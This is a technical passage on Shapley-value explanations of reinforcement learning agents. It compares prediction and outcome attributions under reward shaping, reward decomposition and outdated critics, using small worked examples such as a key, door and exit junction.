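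A squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. Returns in this game range from -2 to 1, and each total is divided among eight features, so errors that large could change which feature ranks first. The result shows that the method works here but leaves some doubt about close rankings.

Errors also pass from one network to the next. The outcome value function was less accurate when it learned from the approximate averaged policy than from the exact one, and the attribution network was less accurate when it learned from approximate outcome values. Learning outcome values from stored experience took fewer updates than learning them from newly collected data, but it only works if the stored experience covers the states that the altered policy reaches.

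Beechey and Şimşek measured how training time grows using Hypercube, a grid with $n$ dimensions and side length $l$, which has $n$ features and $l^n$ states. They counted the updates needed to reduce the error to 0.01 for behaviour and prediction attributions. They left out outcome attributions because they couldn't compute exact values for the larger grids. The count grew roughly as a power of the number of states. For a fixed number of states, the number of features made little difference. For example, a grid with 3 dimensions and side 4 has 64 states, and so does one with 6 dimensions and side 2. In practice, adding features usually adds states too, so it still usually increases training time.

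### Larger games without exact answers

Beechey and Şimşek also trained the networks ten times each on three larger versions of Mastermind. The table shows how many updates, in millions, the networks needed to converge.

| Features | States (at least) | Prediction, masked network | Prediction, attribution network | Outcome, attribution network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.08 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
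| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.07 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 36 | 280 billion | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.56 |

Training time stayed about the same while the number of states grew more than 6,000-fold. But convergence only means that the loss stopped falling, and nobody can compute the exact attributions in these games to check the learned ones against. Beechey and Şimşek didn't test the outcome value function for convergence, and instead trained it for as many updates as the agent.

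The final losses are also inconclusive. The outcome attribution network's loss rose from 0.16 with 24 features to 0.76 with 36. The increase could reflect a worse fit, but the larger games also have larger rewards, and even exact Shapley values leave some loss when features interact. In the simple-majority parliament, for example, no three shares could match the value of every coalition.

One published example gives some reason for caution. In the 36-feature game, the agent has to find a four-letter code and has made four guesses:

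| Guess | Letters in the right place | Letters in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| AACA | 1 | 0 |
| CCCC | 3 | 0 |
| CBCC | 2 | 2 |
| BCCC | 2 | 2 |

The agent then guesses CCCB. The approximate behaviour attribution gives most of the credit to the second, third and fourth guesses and almost none to the first. Beechey and Şimşek find this logical because they consider the first guess redundant by then. However, the other three guesses leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB, and only the clue for the first guess, AACA, rules out CCBC. The low attribution may be an approximation error, or the agent might have guessed CCCB even without that clue. Without exact values, there is no way to tell which from the attribution.

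### Old data and changing policies

The prediction networks should learn from states that the current policy visits, but sometimes only data from earlier policies is available. The ideal weight for each old visit is the ratio of how often the current policy reaches that state to how often the earlier policy did. Those frequencies are unknown, so FastSVERL uses a form of importance sampling that weights each visit by the ratio of action probabilities, $\pi(a \mid s) / \pi_t(a \mid s)$, where $\pi_t$ is the policy that produced the visit.

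In Mastermind-222, weighting the old data reduced the error, but using new data from the current policy reduced it further. In the gridworld, raw weights did worse than no weights, and weights scaled to sum to one within each training batch did best. Clipping extreme weights made the results worse.

It is unclear why the weights helped, because they don't correct for how often the agent reaches a state. Suppose an old policy went left or right equally often in some state and the current one always goes left. Old visits followed by a left turn get a weight of 2 and the others get 0. The average weight is 1, so the state counts as much as before, even if the current policy never reaches it. A proper correction would also need the ratios from earlier steps in the episode.

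Another option is to train the explanation networks alongside the agent. Beechey and Şimşek tried 1, 2, 10 and 50 explanation updates per policy update in Mastermind-222. With 1 or 2, the error in the prediction attributions jumped when the agent's return rose sharply, because the networks still reflected the earlier policy. With 10 or 50, the error stayed fairly low. Getting accurate attributions during training may therefore require far more updates to the explanation networks than to the agent.

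### Leaving out the first network

Training the masked network takes at least as long as training the attribution network, and its errors carry over. Beechey and Şimşek found that they could do without it. Whenever the attribution network needs a coalition value, they pick one random visited state $s'$ that matches the known features and use $\hat V(s')$ instead:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{C \sim w}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[\hat V(s') - v_s(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i(s;\theta)\Bigr]^2$$

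The critic's value at a single sampled state is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the coalition value, so the noise adds a constant to the expected loss and doesn't change which attributions minimise it. Computing the remaining term, $v_s(\emptyset)$, takes one pass of the critic over the logged states.

For behaviour attributions in Mastermind-222, this halved the total training time. The network finished training before the two-network version had completed its first stage, and it was as accurate as one trained on exact coalition values. Prediction attributions also improved. Outcome attributions sped up only a little, because most of their computation goes into estimating returns, not averaging the policy. Like the sampling procedures, the method needs matching states in the log.

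### What each attribution requires

Computing a prediction attribution requires only the critic and a log of states the agent visited under the policy in question. The log doesn't have to include actions or rewards, and the agent doesn't have to run again.

An outcome attribution also needs the policy and the returns that follow from actions the agent may not normally take. In state 1 of the gridworld, the trained agent always goes east, so a log of its behaviour doesn't show what happens when it goes north. The analyst has to try that action in the environment or find older data that includes it. A value network trained without such data will still output an estimate for going north, but that estimate isn't based on observed returns for that action in state 1.

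## What each attribution says about the source of reward

Even an exact attribution may not show which event the agent was rewarded for. One way to test this is to take a task small enough to solve by hand, change which event earns the reward, and see whether the attributions change.

### A junction with a door and an exit

In each episode, an agent searches a storeroom, finds a key with probability 0.5, and arrives at a junction. The door there gives a reward of 10 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't. The exit gives 2 either way. Both choices end the episode, and there is no discounting. The agent takes the door if it has the key and the exit if it doesn't, which is optimal, and its critic is accurate.

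The analyst compares only visits to the junction, so the agent's position is fixed and the key's status is the only feature that varies. With only one varying feature, the Shapley value requires no averaging. It is the value function's output when the key's status is known minus its output when the status is unknown.

| | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the junction | 10 | 2 |
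| Observer's forecast if the key's status is unknown | 6 | 6 |
| Prediction attribution of the key feature | +4 | -4 |
| Agent's return if it can't see whether it has the key | 6 | 1 |
| Outcome attribution of the key feature | +4 | +1 |

The prediction attributions describe how an observer's expectation of reward changes as they learn the state's features. Someone who knows only that the agent is at the junction expects 6 more points. Learning that the agent has the key raises this expectation to 10, and learning that it has no key lowers it to 2.

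The outcome attributions measure how much seeing the key status improves the agent's choice. An agent that can't see whether it has the key follows its usual mix of actions and takes the door half the time. If it has the key, it averages 6 points instead of 10, so seeing the key adds 4 points. If it has no key, it averages 1 point instead of 2, so seeing that the key is missing adds 1 point. The outcome attribution for a missing key is positive because this information helps the agent choose, even though the prediction attribution is negative.

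The two +4s are equal by coincidence. Each is 10 minus the average of 10 and 2, but the 2 in the prediction game is what the agent gets without a key, and the 2 in the outcome game is what it would get by taking the exit with the key. If the exit gave nothing to agents with a key, the outcome attribution with the key would rise to +5. The agent's values and prediction attributions would stay the same, because it never takes the exit when it has the key.

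This agent gets 10 points with the key and 2 without it, so having the key is worth 8 points to it. Neither +4 attribution means that 4 of the 10 points came from the key. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms and that people easily read causes into them.

### Moving the payment

Suppose every opened door leads to a room with a statue, which the agent always touches before the episode ends. The designer moves the 10-point reward from opening the door to touching the statue. An agent with the key still collects 10 points after leaving the junction, but one step later than before. Every number in the table stays the same, so nobody can tell from the junction's attributions whether the designer rewarded opening the door or touching the statue.

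Discounting doesn't solve this, because a reader could work out from the attributions that the payment came late only if they already knew its size. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the delayed payment would be worth 9 at the junction, and the attributions with the key would both shrink to +3.5. But a payment of about 11.1 for the statue would bring them back to +4.

*RUDDER* (2018), a paper about learning from delayed rewards, calls such pairs of tasks strictly return-equivalent, meaning that they differ only in how they distribute reward and have the same expected return for every episode and every policy. They also have the same optimal policies, so watching a perfectly trained agent wouldn't show where the reward comes from either.

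Ranking the junction's attributions, averaging them or training another model on them would not make the door and the statue easier to tell apart. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study what people can infer about a reward function from various kinds of data. If two reward functions produce the same data, no one can tell them apart using that data or anything computed from it.

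The result depends on comparing only visits to the junction. Suppose the observer might not know the agent's position either, so the forecasts average over both the junction and the statue room. The agent keeps its key after opening the door, so it visits the junction with a key, the junction without one and the room equally often. The room is worth 0 if the door gives the reward and 10 if the statue does. At the junction with the key, moving the reward from the door to the statue raises the key's prediction attribution from 2.5 to about 3.3 and lowers the position's from 3.5 to about -0.7. The outcome attributions stay at 4 for the key and 0 for the position.

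This makes the prediction attributions sensitive to the move, but someone who saw only the 3.3 and the -0.7 still couldn't infer that the statue was rewarded. Anyone with the critic's estimates for both places can more easily compare them directly. The expected reward for a step equals the value before the step minus the discounted value after it. If the door carries the reward, the value drops from 10 to 0 when the agent goes through. If the statue does, the value stays at 10 until the agent touches it. This check requires an accurate critic and knowledge of which states follow which, but not Shapley values.

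### Paying part of the reward in advance

A reward can also move to a point before the junction. Designers often do something similar to speed up learning by adding rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. This can go wrong, as in a well-known case that Klassen (2016) recounts in slides on the subject. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle, rewarding it for riding towards a goal but not penalising it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

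Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave a way to avoid this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer picks a potential $\Phi(s)$, any function that assigns a number to each state, and adds the following reward to each step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a state with a higher potential gives the agent a bonus, and moving back takes the bonus away, so going in circles earns no net bonus. It has been proved that this potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other added reward may change them unless the designer knows more about the environment.

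At the junction, let the potential be 8 when the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including after the episode ends. The agent now gets 8 points for finding the key and loses 8 when it leaves the junction with it, whichever way it goes. The total reward for every possible episode is the same as before. The rewards for leaving the junction are not:

| Reward for | Original | Shaped |
|---|---|---|
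| Door, with the key | 10 | 2 |
| Exit, with the key | 2 | -6 |
| Door, without the key | 0 | 0 |
| Exit, without the key | 2 | 2 |

The agent's best choice is still the door if it has the key and the exit if it doesn't. But the junction is now worth 2 in both cases, so an observer predicts 2 whether or not they know if the agent has the key, and the key's prediction attribution is 0.

The outcome attributions do not change. If the agent has the key but can't see it, it gets 2 or -6 with equal probability, which averages -2. Seeing the key raises this to 2, a gain of 4. If the agent doesn't have the key, nothing has changed, so the attribution is still +1.

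An agent that arrives with the key has already received 8 of its 10 points, so it has 2 left to collect, as does an agent without the key. Prediction attributions depend on this remaining reward, while outcome attributions depend on how useful information is for choosing actions. An agent with the key still ends up 8 points worse off if it chooses the exit by mistake.

### Why shaping cancels in the outcome game

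The same thing happens in any task, provided that the policy stays fixed and the potential is zero wherever an episode can end. Take any sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$ and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of the states between the first and last cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to physics, where the energy needed to move an object through certain force fields depends only on the start and end points. If the last state has a potential of zero, shaping lowers the return from $s_0$ by exactly $\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. In tasks that never end, the last term vanishes if $\gamma < 1$ and the potential is bounded.

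In the outcome game, the agent starts from the same state $s$ for every coalition $C$. Hiding features changes its actions, and therefore its path, but the path doesn't affect what shaping takes away. If primes mark the shaped task,

$$v'_s(C) = v_s(C) - \Phi(s) \qquad \text{for every } C$$

A Shapley value is built from differences between coalitions, so subtracting the same number from all of them leaves every outcome attribution unchanged.

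In the prediction game, the observer averages over different states for different coalitions, and those states can have different potentials. Shaping lowers the value of each state by its own potential, so an accurate critic learns $\hat V - \Phi$, and the coalition values become

$$v'_s(C) = v_s(C) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(S) \mid S_C = s_C]$$

Because Shapley values are linear, each feature's new prediction attribution is its old one minus its share of the potential. At the junction with the key, the potential is 8 and averages 4 over all visits, so the key's share is +4. The old attribution was also +4, so the new one is 0. Without the key, both the old attribution and the share are -4, so the new attribution is again 0.

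### Shaping can produce almost any prediction attribution

A designer can choose any potential that is zero at the end of an episode, and so can subtract almost anything from the critic's values. Suppose the walls of the junction are red or blue at random and the potential is 8 for red walls, whether or not the agent has the key. The colour has no effect on the agent's choice or on the total reward for an episode. The colour's outcome attribution is zero, but its prediction attribution is -4 when the walls are red and +4 when they are blue, as large in magnitude as the key's.

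Potentials that help the agent learn also remove attributions that an analyst might want to see. Klassen points out that a potential equal to the optimal value function would make every optimal value zero, which would make learning easy. *RUDDER* similarly redistributes reward so that expected future reward is zero. In such a task, an optimal agent's prediction attributions would be zero in every state, but its outcome attributions would be the same as without shaping.

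Ng, Harada and Russell's experiments came close to this ideal. In one, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and loses a point per step. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Their potential was an estimate of each square's value, calculated as minus its distance from the goal, divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential. If the estimate were exact, the full potential would remove the coordinates' prediction attributions and the half potential would halve them.

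In a harder version, the agent has to collect numbered flags in order, and one of the potentials depends only on how many it has collected. Subtracting that potential changes the attribution of the flag count. The coordinates keep their attributions with marginal fill-in, but their attributions can also change with conditional fill-in, because the agent's position provides information about which flags it has.

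Shaping is still used, and the potential may change while the agent trains. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a potential that estimates how close a state is to the goal, and keeps improving that potential throughout training. The guarantee about optimal policies still holds, but the values the critic has to learn change with the potential. A feature's prediction attribution can therefore differ between two stages of training even if the agent's behaviour and the underlying task stay the same. To compare the attributions, an analyst would first need to know the potential at each stage and add it back to the critic's estimates.

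### When the cancellation fails

If the potential isn't zero at the end of an episode, shaping can also affect outcome attributions. Suppose opening the door uses up the key, taking the exit doesn't, and the designer still applies the potential of 8 for holding a key after the episode ends. Taking the exit with the key then gives $2 + 8 - 8 = 2$, and opening the door gives $10 + 0 - 8 = 2$. The agent no longer has a reason to prefer the door, and when it holds the key, the key's outcome attribution falls from +4 to 0. With a potential of 9, the exit would be better and the optimal policy would change. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a proof by Grześ that a potential of zero in all terminal states is the only requirement for tasks with finite episodes.

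Estimating outcome attributions means running the agent, and an analyst can cause the same problem by accident by stopping long runs after a fixed number of steps. A run that stops in a state with a high potential keeps a bonus that the agent would later have lost. The leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ depends on the state the agent reached, which depends on what it could observe. Using the original rewards for these runs, if they are available, avoids the problem.

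The policy also has to stay the same. Shaping preserves the set of optimal policies, but an agent that trains for a limited time may not reach one of them, and if there are several, it may learn a different one than it would without shaping. An agent retrained with shaping can therefore act differently and so have different outcome attributions.

### Attributions without any reward

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its action values. Wiewiora proves that, given the same experiences, the two agents change their estimates identically throughout training. They also choose each action with the same probability, as long as their choices depend only on differences between the action values in a state. Most common ways of choosing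 actions meet this condition.

At the junction, one agent starts with all its action values at zero and gets the shaping rewards. The other starts with action values of 8 when it has the key and 0 when it doesn't, and gets only the original rewards. The table shows the key's prediction attributions, based on each state's highest action value.

| Agent | Junction values before training | Prediction attributions before training | Junction values after training | Prediction attributions after training |
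|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped, starts at zero | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Unshaped, starts at the potential | 8 and 0 | +4 and -4 | 10 and 2 | +4 and -4 |

The unshaped agent's critic has the same attributions before and after training. Before training, the agent hasn't received any reward, so the attributions come entirely from the starting values. A reader can't tell this from the attributions alone.

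At each stage, the two agents have the same outcome attributions. Before training, each agent picks at random between the door and the exit, with or without the key. Hiding the key therefore changes nothing, and the outcome attributions are zero. After training, they are +4 and +1.

The influence of an agent's initial value estimates fades as it learns, but only in states it visits often enough. In a large task, many of the states an observer averages over may still have estimates close to their initial values.

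### The case for prediction attributions as evidence

A critic learns from rewards, and under good conditions its attributions carry some information about them. If the critic is accurate, nobody has shaped the reward, and the key's prediction attribution at the junction is +4, the agent can expect more reward from there on with the key than it can on average. Some rewarded event must be more common, or give more reward, after the agent arrives with a key. This inference is sound, and it may be enough in a task with one rewarded event.

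Identifying a particular source from there also requires assuming that the key is linked to only one event that could have been rewarded. This assumption fails in the statue example, where every agent that opens the door also touches the statue. Trained agents tend to make the problem worse because they repeat the same successful sequence of actions, so the events in it nearly always occur together. An analyst could separate the events by placing the agent behind an open door with no statue, but the evidence would then come from the experiment rather than the attribution.

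A reward can also contribute a lot to the value without affecting any feature's attribution. Suppose the designer adds 5 points for finishing an episode, whichever way the agent goes. The junction is now worth 15 with the key and 7 without it. The new reward accounts for a third of the value with the key and most of it without, but it also raises the baseline by 5 points, so all four attributions in the first table stay the same.

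A zero attribution also doesn't show that a feature had nothing to do with reward. In the shaped task, the agent received 8 points for finding the key, but the key's prediction attribution at the junction is zero because those points are in the past.

### The case for outcome attributions as evidence

Outcome attributions avoid several of these problems because a critic's errors and starting values don't affect them, and proper shaping cancels out. If an agent loses 4 points when it can't see the key, those points seem to come from whatever the key gives access to.

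A feature's outcome attribution depends on how often the agent would choose wrongly without the feature and how much reward it would lose each time, rather than on the feature's connection to a reward. Both can change while the source of the agent's reward stays the same. For example, lowering the exit's reward for agents with a key raised the outcome attribution to +5, although the agent never collects that reward.

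The probability of a mistake depends on the policy. Suppose an agent that finds the door locked can walk on to the exit and still collect its 2 points. One agent takes the door only if it has the key, as before. Another always tries the door first. Both agents get 10 points with the key and 2 without it, and both are optimal. For both, the key's prediction attribution is +4 when the agent has it and -4 when it doesn't. The key's outcome attributions for the first agent are +4 with the key and 0 without it. For the second, both outcome attributions are 0, because it would do the same thing if it couldn't see the key.

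Rachum and colleagues observed that a feature central to how the environment works can get an attribution of zero, and the agent that always tries the door fits this. A reader would be misled only by taking the zero to mean that the agent could do without the key itself.

A feature can have a negative outcome attribution even when it identifies where the agent will be rewarded. In the taxi task that Beechey and colleagues studied in 2023, the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. It loses one point for each action and another 10 for trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place, and it gains 20 for a correct drop-off. In one state where the passenger is still waiting, seeing the destination lowers the agent's expected return, because an agent that sees the destination but not the passenger's location becomes more likely to drive to the destination with an empty taxi.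 The passenger's location matters more in that state, although the agent receives the large reward only at the destination.

### Attributing to past experience instead

Provenance concerns past events, so it may make more sense to divide credit among the agent's past experiences than among the features of its current state. Rachum and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Hu and colleagues. It scores each record of a training step (the state, action, reward and so on) by how strongly it pushed the agent towards a particular action or a higher return. The score compares the direction in which that record changed the agent's parameters with the direction that would increase the quantity of interest.

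However, the method covers only one round of training at a time, and rewards often affect a state's value over several rounds. In the three-cell corridor, for example, cell 1 gets its value of 8.1 on the third walk. If each walk is one round, the only record from that walk that affects cell 1's value is the step from cell 1 to cell 2, which has a reward of zero. Tracing the 8.1 back to the reward of 10 would require following the reward's effects from round to round, which the method doesn't do.

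## Separating reward sources and finding outdated values

The attributions at the junction couldn't show whether the designer rewarded opening the door or touching the statue, because they divide a total that already combines all the rewards. To identify which rewards contribute to the value, an analyst has to track each reward separately from the start.

### A table of features and rewards

Many reward functions are sums of reward components, $R = \sum_c R_c$. The return is then the sum of the components' returns, and the same goes for its expected value:

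$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_c V_c^\pi(s)$$

Here $V_c^\pi$ is the return the agent can expect from component $c$ alone while it follows its usual policy, which aims at the total. If the analyst fits a critic $\hat V_c$ to each component and adds them up to get $\hat V$, the linearity axiom splits every feature's attribution in the same way:

$$\phi_i(\hat V) = \sum_c \phi_i(\hat V_c)$$

Outcome attributions split too, since hiding a feature changes the agent's actions in the same way whichever reward the analyst is counting.

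At the junction, where the door pays 10 to an agent with the key and the exit pays 2 to anyone, the split looks like this:

| | Door reward | Exit reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with the key | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Value without the key | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Key's prediction attribution, with the key | +5 | -1 | +4 |
| Key's prediction attribution, without the key | -5 | +1 | -4 |
| Key's outcome attribution, with the key | +5 | -1 | +4 |
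| Key's outcome attribution, without the key | 0 | +1 | +1 |

If more features varied, each would have its own set of entries. The totals did not show the -1 for the exit reward. An observer who doesn't know whether the agent has the key expects 1 point from the exit on average. Learning that the agent has it lowers that expectation to 0, because the agent will take the door instead.

The two games differ in only one entry, the door reward without the key. An observer who doesn't know about the key expects 5 points from the door, so learning that there is no key lowers the forecast by 5. The agent can't get anything from the door without a key, whether or not it sees that the key is missing, so the outcome attribution is 0. The agent gains only exit reward from seeing that it has no key.

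If the designer moves the reward from the door to the statue and logs it as a statue reward, the door column drops to zero, its entries move to a statue column, and only the totals stay the same.

A shaping reward can also have its own column. In the shaped task, that column would hold the -4 and +4 that cancelled the key's prediction attributions.

The rows of values are worth keeping next to the attributions, because a reward that doesn't depend on the key, like the 5 points for finishing, would have a column of zeros in the attributions.

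### Learning a critic for each reward

Researchers separated rewards to speed up learning before they did so to explain decisions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* credits Russell and Zimdars (2003) and Van Seijen and colleagues (2017) with earlier versions of the idea. Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, then had programmers annotate their code with meaningful reward types to explain a program's learned decisions.

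Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, worked out how to learn component values that are correct. Their method, drQ, keeps one table of action values per component. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with component reward $r_c$, it updates each table using the action that is best for the total:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\bigl[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^+)\bigr], \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s', a')$$

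An earlier method, HRA, computed each component's value as if the agent would take the best action for that component. One step before the junction, HRA would then credit an agent holding the key with 10 from the door and 2 from the exit, a total of 12, although the agent can only take one of them. The exit reward would be worth 2 with or without the key, so its attribution would be 0 instead of -1. A feature-by-source table therefore needs component critics that all evaluate the policy the agent follows.

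Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this failure in a grid with cliffs, monsters, gold and treasure. Standing directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. The values of its gold component were based on the agent still being able to go back for the gold, so every action that put off the treasure had a higher estimated value than taking it. In the same grid, the component values from a neural-network version of drQ ended up almost equal to the exact ones. Juozapaitis and colleagues also proved that, in the table version, every component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy.

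*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to agents with a separate policy and critic. The critic has one output per component, and the policy learns from their weighted sum. A simple version performed worse than SAC, the algorithm it was based on. After two changes to the training procedure, it slightly outperformed SAC across eight control tasks, so learning the components separately need not reduce performance.

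Both papers report that a component's size is a poor guide to its effect on decisions. In Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that shaping rewards for speed and distance almost entirely governed their trained agents' choices, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. MacGlashan and colleagues measure a component's influence by how much the direction of the next policy update would change without it, so a large reward that the agent gets whatever it does has almost no influence.

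### Components and feature attributions together

Computing Shapley values for component critics requires no new theory, but no work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have published the full table. The closest precedent is still *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), which paired reward bars with saliency maps, images that highlight influential parts of the input. Saliency scores generally don't add up to the value of the bar they explain, so they can't fill in the table.

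*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to answer an engineer's questions about an agent that controls water levels in four connected tanks. One tool uses SHAP to divide the agent's action among the state variables, so the engineer can see which water levels influenced a pump's voltage. Another splits the expected return by objective, after a language model rewrites the reward code to return each part separately. Neither tool divides one objective's expected return among the water levels.

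In *VRAIL*, Kim, Jang and Han (2025) fitted a weighted sum of 19 features to the value estimates of an agent in the taxi task. Averaged over ten training runs, the largest weight was on whether the passenger was in the taxi. They read this as a subgoal the agent had found, and note that it fits the 10-point penalty for wrong pickups and drop-offs. But having the passenger aboard could also raise the value because the 20-point reward for drop-off is closer, or because fewer moves remain, each with a 1-point penalty. Separate critics for the three rewards would distinguish these explanations, which a single total value leaves open.

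*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* likewise computes its attributions from a single critic for the total reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* puts feature importance and expected outcomes in separate families, with 54 works in the first and 31 in the second, which includes reward decomposition. It lists only four more works that use both kinds of explanation, and describes their output as things like sentences generated from templates or human examples, not a joint division of value across features and reward sources.

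### Someone has to choose the components

The table can't be recovered from a critic that learned only the total reward. It also depends on how the designer divided that reward into components. Suppose the designer of the junction had written the reward as 2 points for finishing, 8 more for opening the door with the key, and a 2-point penalty for trying the door without it. Every action would earn the same total reward as before, but the key's prediction attribution of +4 would now consist of +4 for the door bonus and 0 for everything else, instead of the original +5 and -1. Both tables are correct, so the door's contribution is undefined until someone specifies what counts as the door's reward.

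According to *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), a disadvantage of reward decomposition is that it works only where the reward splits naturally into meaningful parts. Researchers have tried to learn the split automatically. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) proposed a new method in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, saying that earlier ones either needed prior knowledge of the environment or made the agent perform worse. Even when a learned split helps the agent learn, its parts aren't labeled, so somebody would still have to check that a given part corresponds to the door.

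An analyst who has the reward code and a log of states and actions can recompute the reward components for each logged step and fit a critic to each component, without retraining the agent. These new critics describe the rewards in the log, so their sum won't match the agent's own critic if that critic learned something else.

### A door that stops paying

Suppose the designer freezes the agent's critic and policy after training, and the door then stops giving a reward. The agent still arrives with the key half the time and still takes the door when it has the key, but it now gets nothing for doing so.

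To see what the key is worth now, the analyst runs the agent in the changed environment and applies the prediction game to the returns it collects. With conditional fill-in, each coalition's value is the average measured return over the visits that match the known features, so the analyst doesn't need to fit another critic. Returns logged before the change wouldn't help, because they would match the old critic's predictions.

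| | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's estimate | 10 | 2 |
| Measured return | 0 | 2 |
| Critic's error | 10 | 0 |
| Key's prediction attribution, critic | +4 | -4 |
| Key's prediction attribution, measured returns | -1 | +1 |
| Difference | +5 | -5 |
| Key's outcome attribution | -1 | +1 |

The critic hasn't changed, so its attributions are the same as before. But measured returns are now lower than average for an agent with the key, which gets 0, while the average return at the junction is 1.

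The difference of 5 has a meaning of its own. By linearity,

$$\phi_i(\hat V) - \phi_i(V^\pi) = \phi_i(\hat V - V^\pi)$$

so subtracting the two attributions gives the attribution of the critic's error. The critic overestimates by 10 with the key and by 0 without it, an average of 5. Learning that the agent has the key raises the expected error from 5 to 10, hence +5.

The -5 without the key means only that the error is 5 lower than average; the critic is exactly right in that state. Because the attributions are relative to the average error, an error that is equally large everywhere gives every feature an attribution of zero. This would happen if a 5-point reward for finishing disappeared, since the critic would then be wrong by 5 in both states. A report of the attributions should therefore include the average error.

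Component critics also let the analyst identify which reward is misestimated. The frozen critics attribute +5 to the key for the door reward and -1 for the exit reward, while the measured returns give 0 and -1, so the error is entirely in the door component.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared predicted and measured returns for each reward component, without computing Shapley values. In Lunar Lander, the predictions for most components matched the measured returns, but the prediction for the landing reward went flat near the end of an episode. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives that reward, and nothing the agent observes changes in the meantime. Adding a feature for the time since the spacecraft stopped moving greatly improved the predictions.

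Estimating values separately for each reward component can expose some errors without any new runs. Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed large positive estimates for components that could only be penalties. They traced these to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early on that later updates amplified. This error would probably go unnoticed in the total value.

### Attributing errors in other models

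Beechey and colleagues define the prediction game for any estimate of the return, accurate or not, and say that judging its accuracy is not their goal. Other researchers have used Shapley values to judge the accuracy of ordinary predictive models, usually by dividing the model's loss among its features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) did this for a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. The researchers deliberately mislabelled some operating rooms partway through the data. The mistake was hard to see in the overall loss, but a plot of one room's contribution to the loss showed clearly when it began. The same kind of plot also revealed data problems that the researchers hadn't introduced.

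*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) compared loss attributions with ordinary ones on a model that predicts deaths from health-survey data. Removing the features that increased the loss, according to the loss attributions, made the model more accurate, but removing features based on the ordinary attributions did not.

A loss attribution differs from a signed-error attribution. At the junction with the key, learning about the key moves the critic's forecast from 6 to 10 when the true return is 0. The squared error rises from 36 to 100, so the key's loss attribution is +64. This correctly shows that the key makes the forecast worse, but not whether the critic is too optimistic or too pessimistic. Because squaring is nonlinear, the +64 also isn't the difference between any two attributions in the table. The signed error is easier to interpret for an outdated value.

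### Why both sides must come from the same game

The outcome attribution can't replace the measured prediction game as the comparison for the critic's attribution, even though it also uses real returns. With the key, it happens to give the right answer, since +4 minus -1 is also 5. Without the key, the comparison gives -4 against +1, the same numbers as when the door still gave a reward and the critic was perfect, so that gap can't be evidence of an outdated critic.

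The two games can differ for reasons unrelated to the critic's accuracy, as they did in the shaped task. With the broken door, the two kinds of attribution based on real returns agree only because the exit gives the same reward with and without the key. If the exit gave no reward to agents with the key, the measured prediction attribution would still be -1, but the outcome attribution would be 0.

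Everything else in the comparison also has to match, including the policy, the discount factor, the reference distribution and the rewards. Suppose the analyst computes the critic's attribution from old visits, half of them with the key, and the attribution for measured returns from new visits, only a tenth of them with the key. The first is +4 and the second is -1.8, a difference of 5.8. But the error's attribution is 5 under the old distribution and 9 under the new one, so 5.8 matches neither. Some methods, including SAC, add a bonus for varied behaviour to the values their critics learn, and leaving that bonus out of the measured returns will make an accurate critic look wrong.

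### What a gap can show

If the analyst has done this properly and has enough runs to rule out noise, a gap shows that the critic's values no longer track the reward the agent collects, but not that the agent has come to want the key for its own sake. The frozen agent has a gap of 5 because it has stopped learning. If anything, the component table counts against the interpretation that the agent wants the key itself, because all of the key's outdated credit is in the door column.

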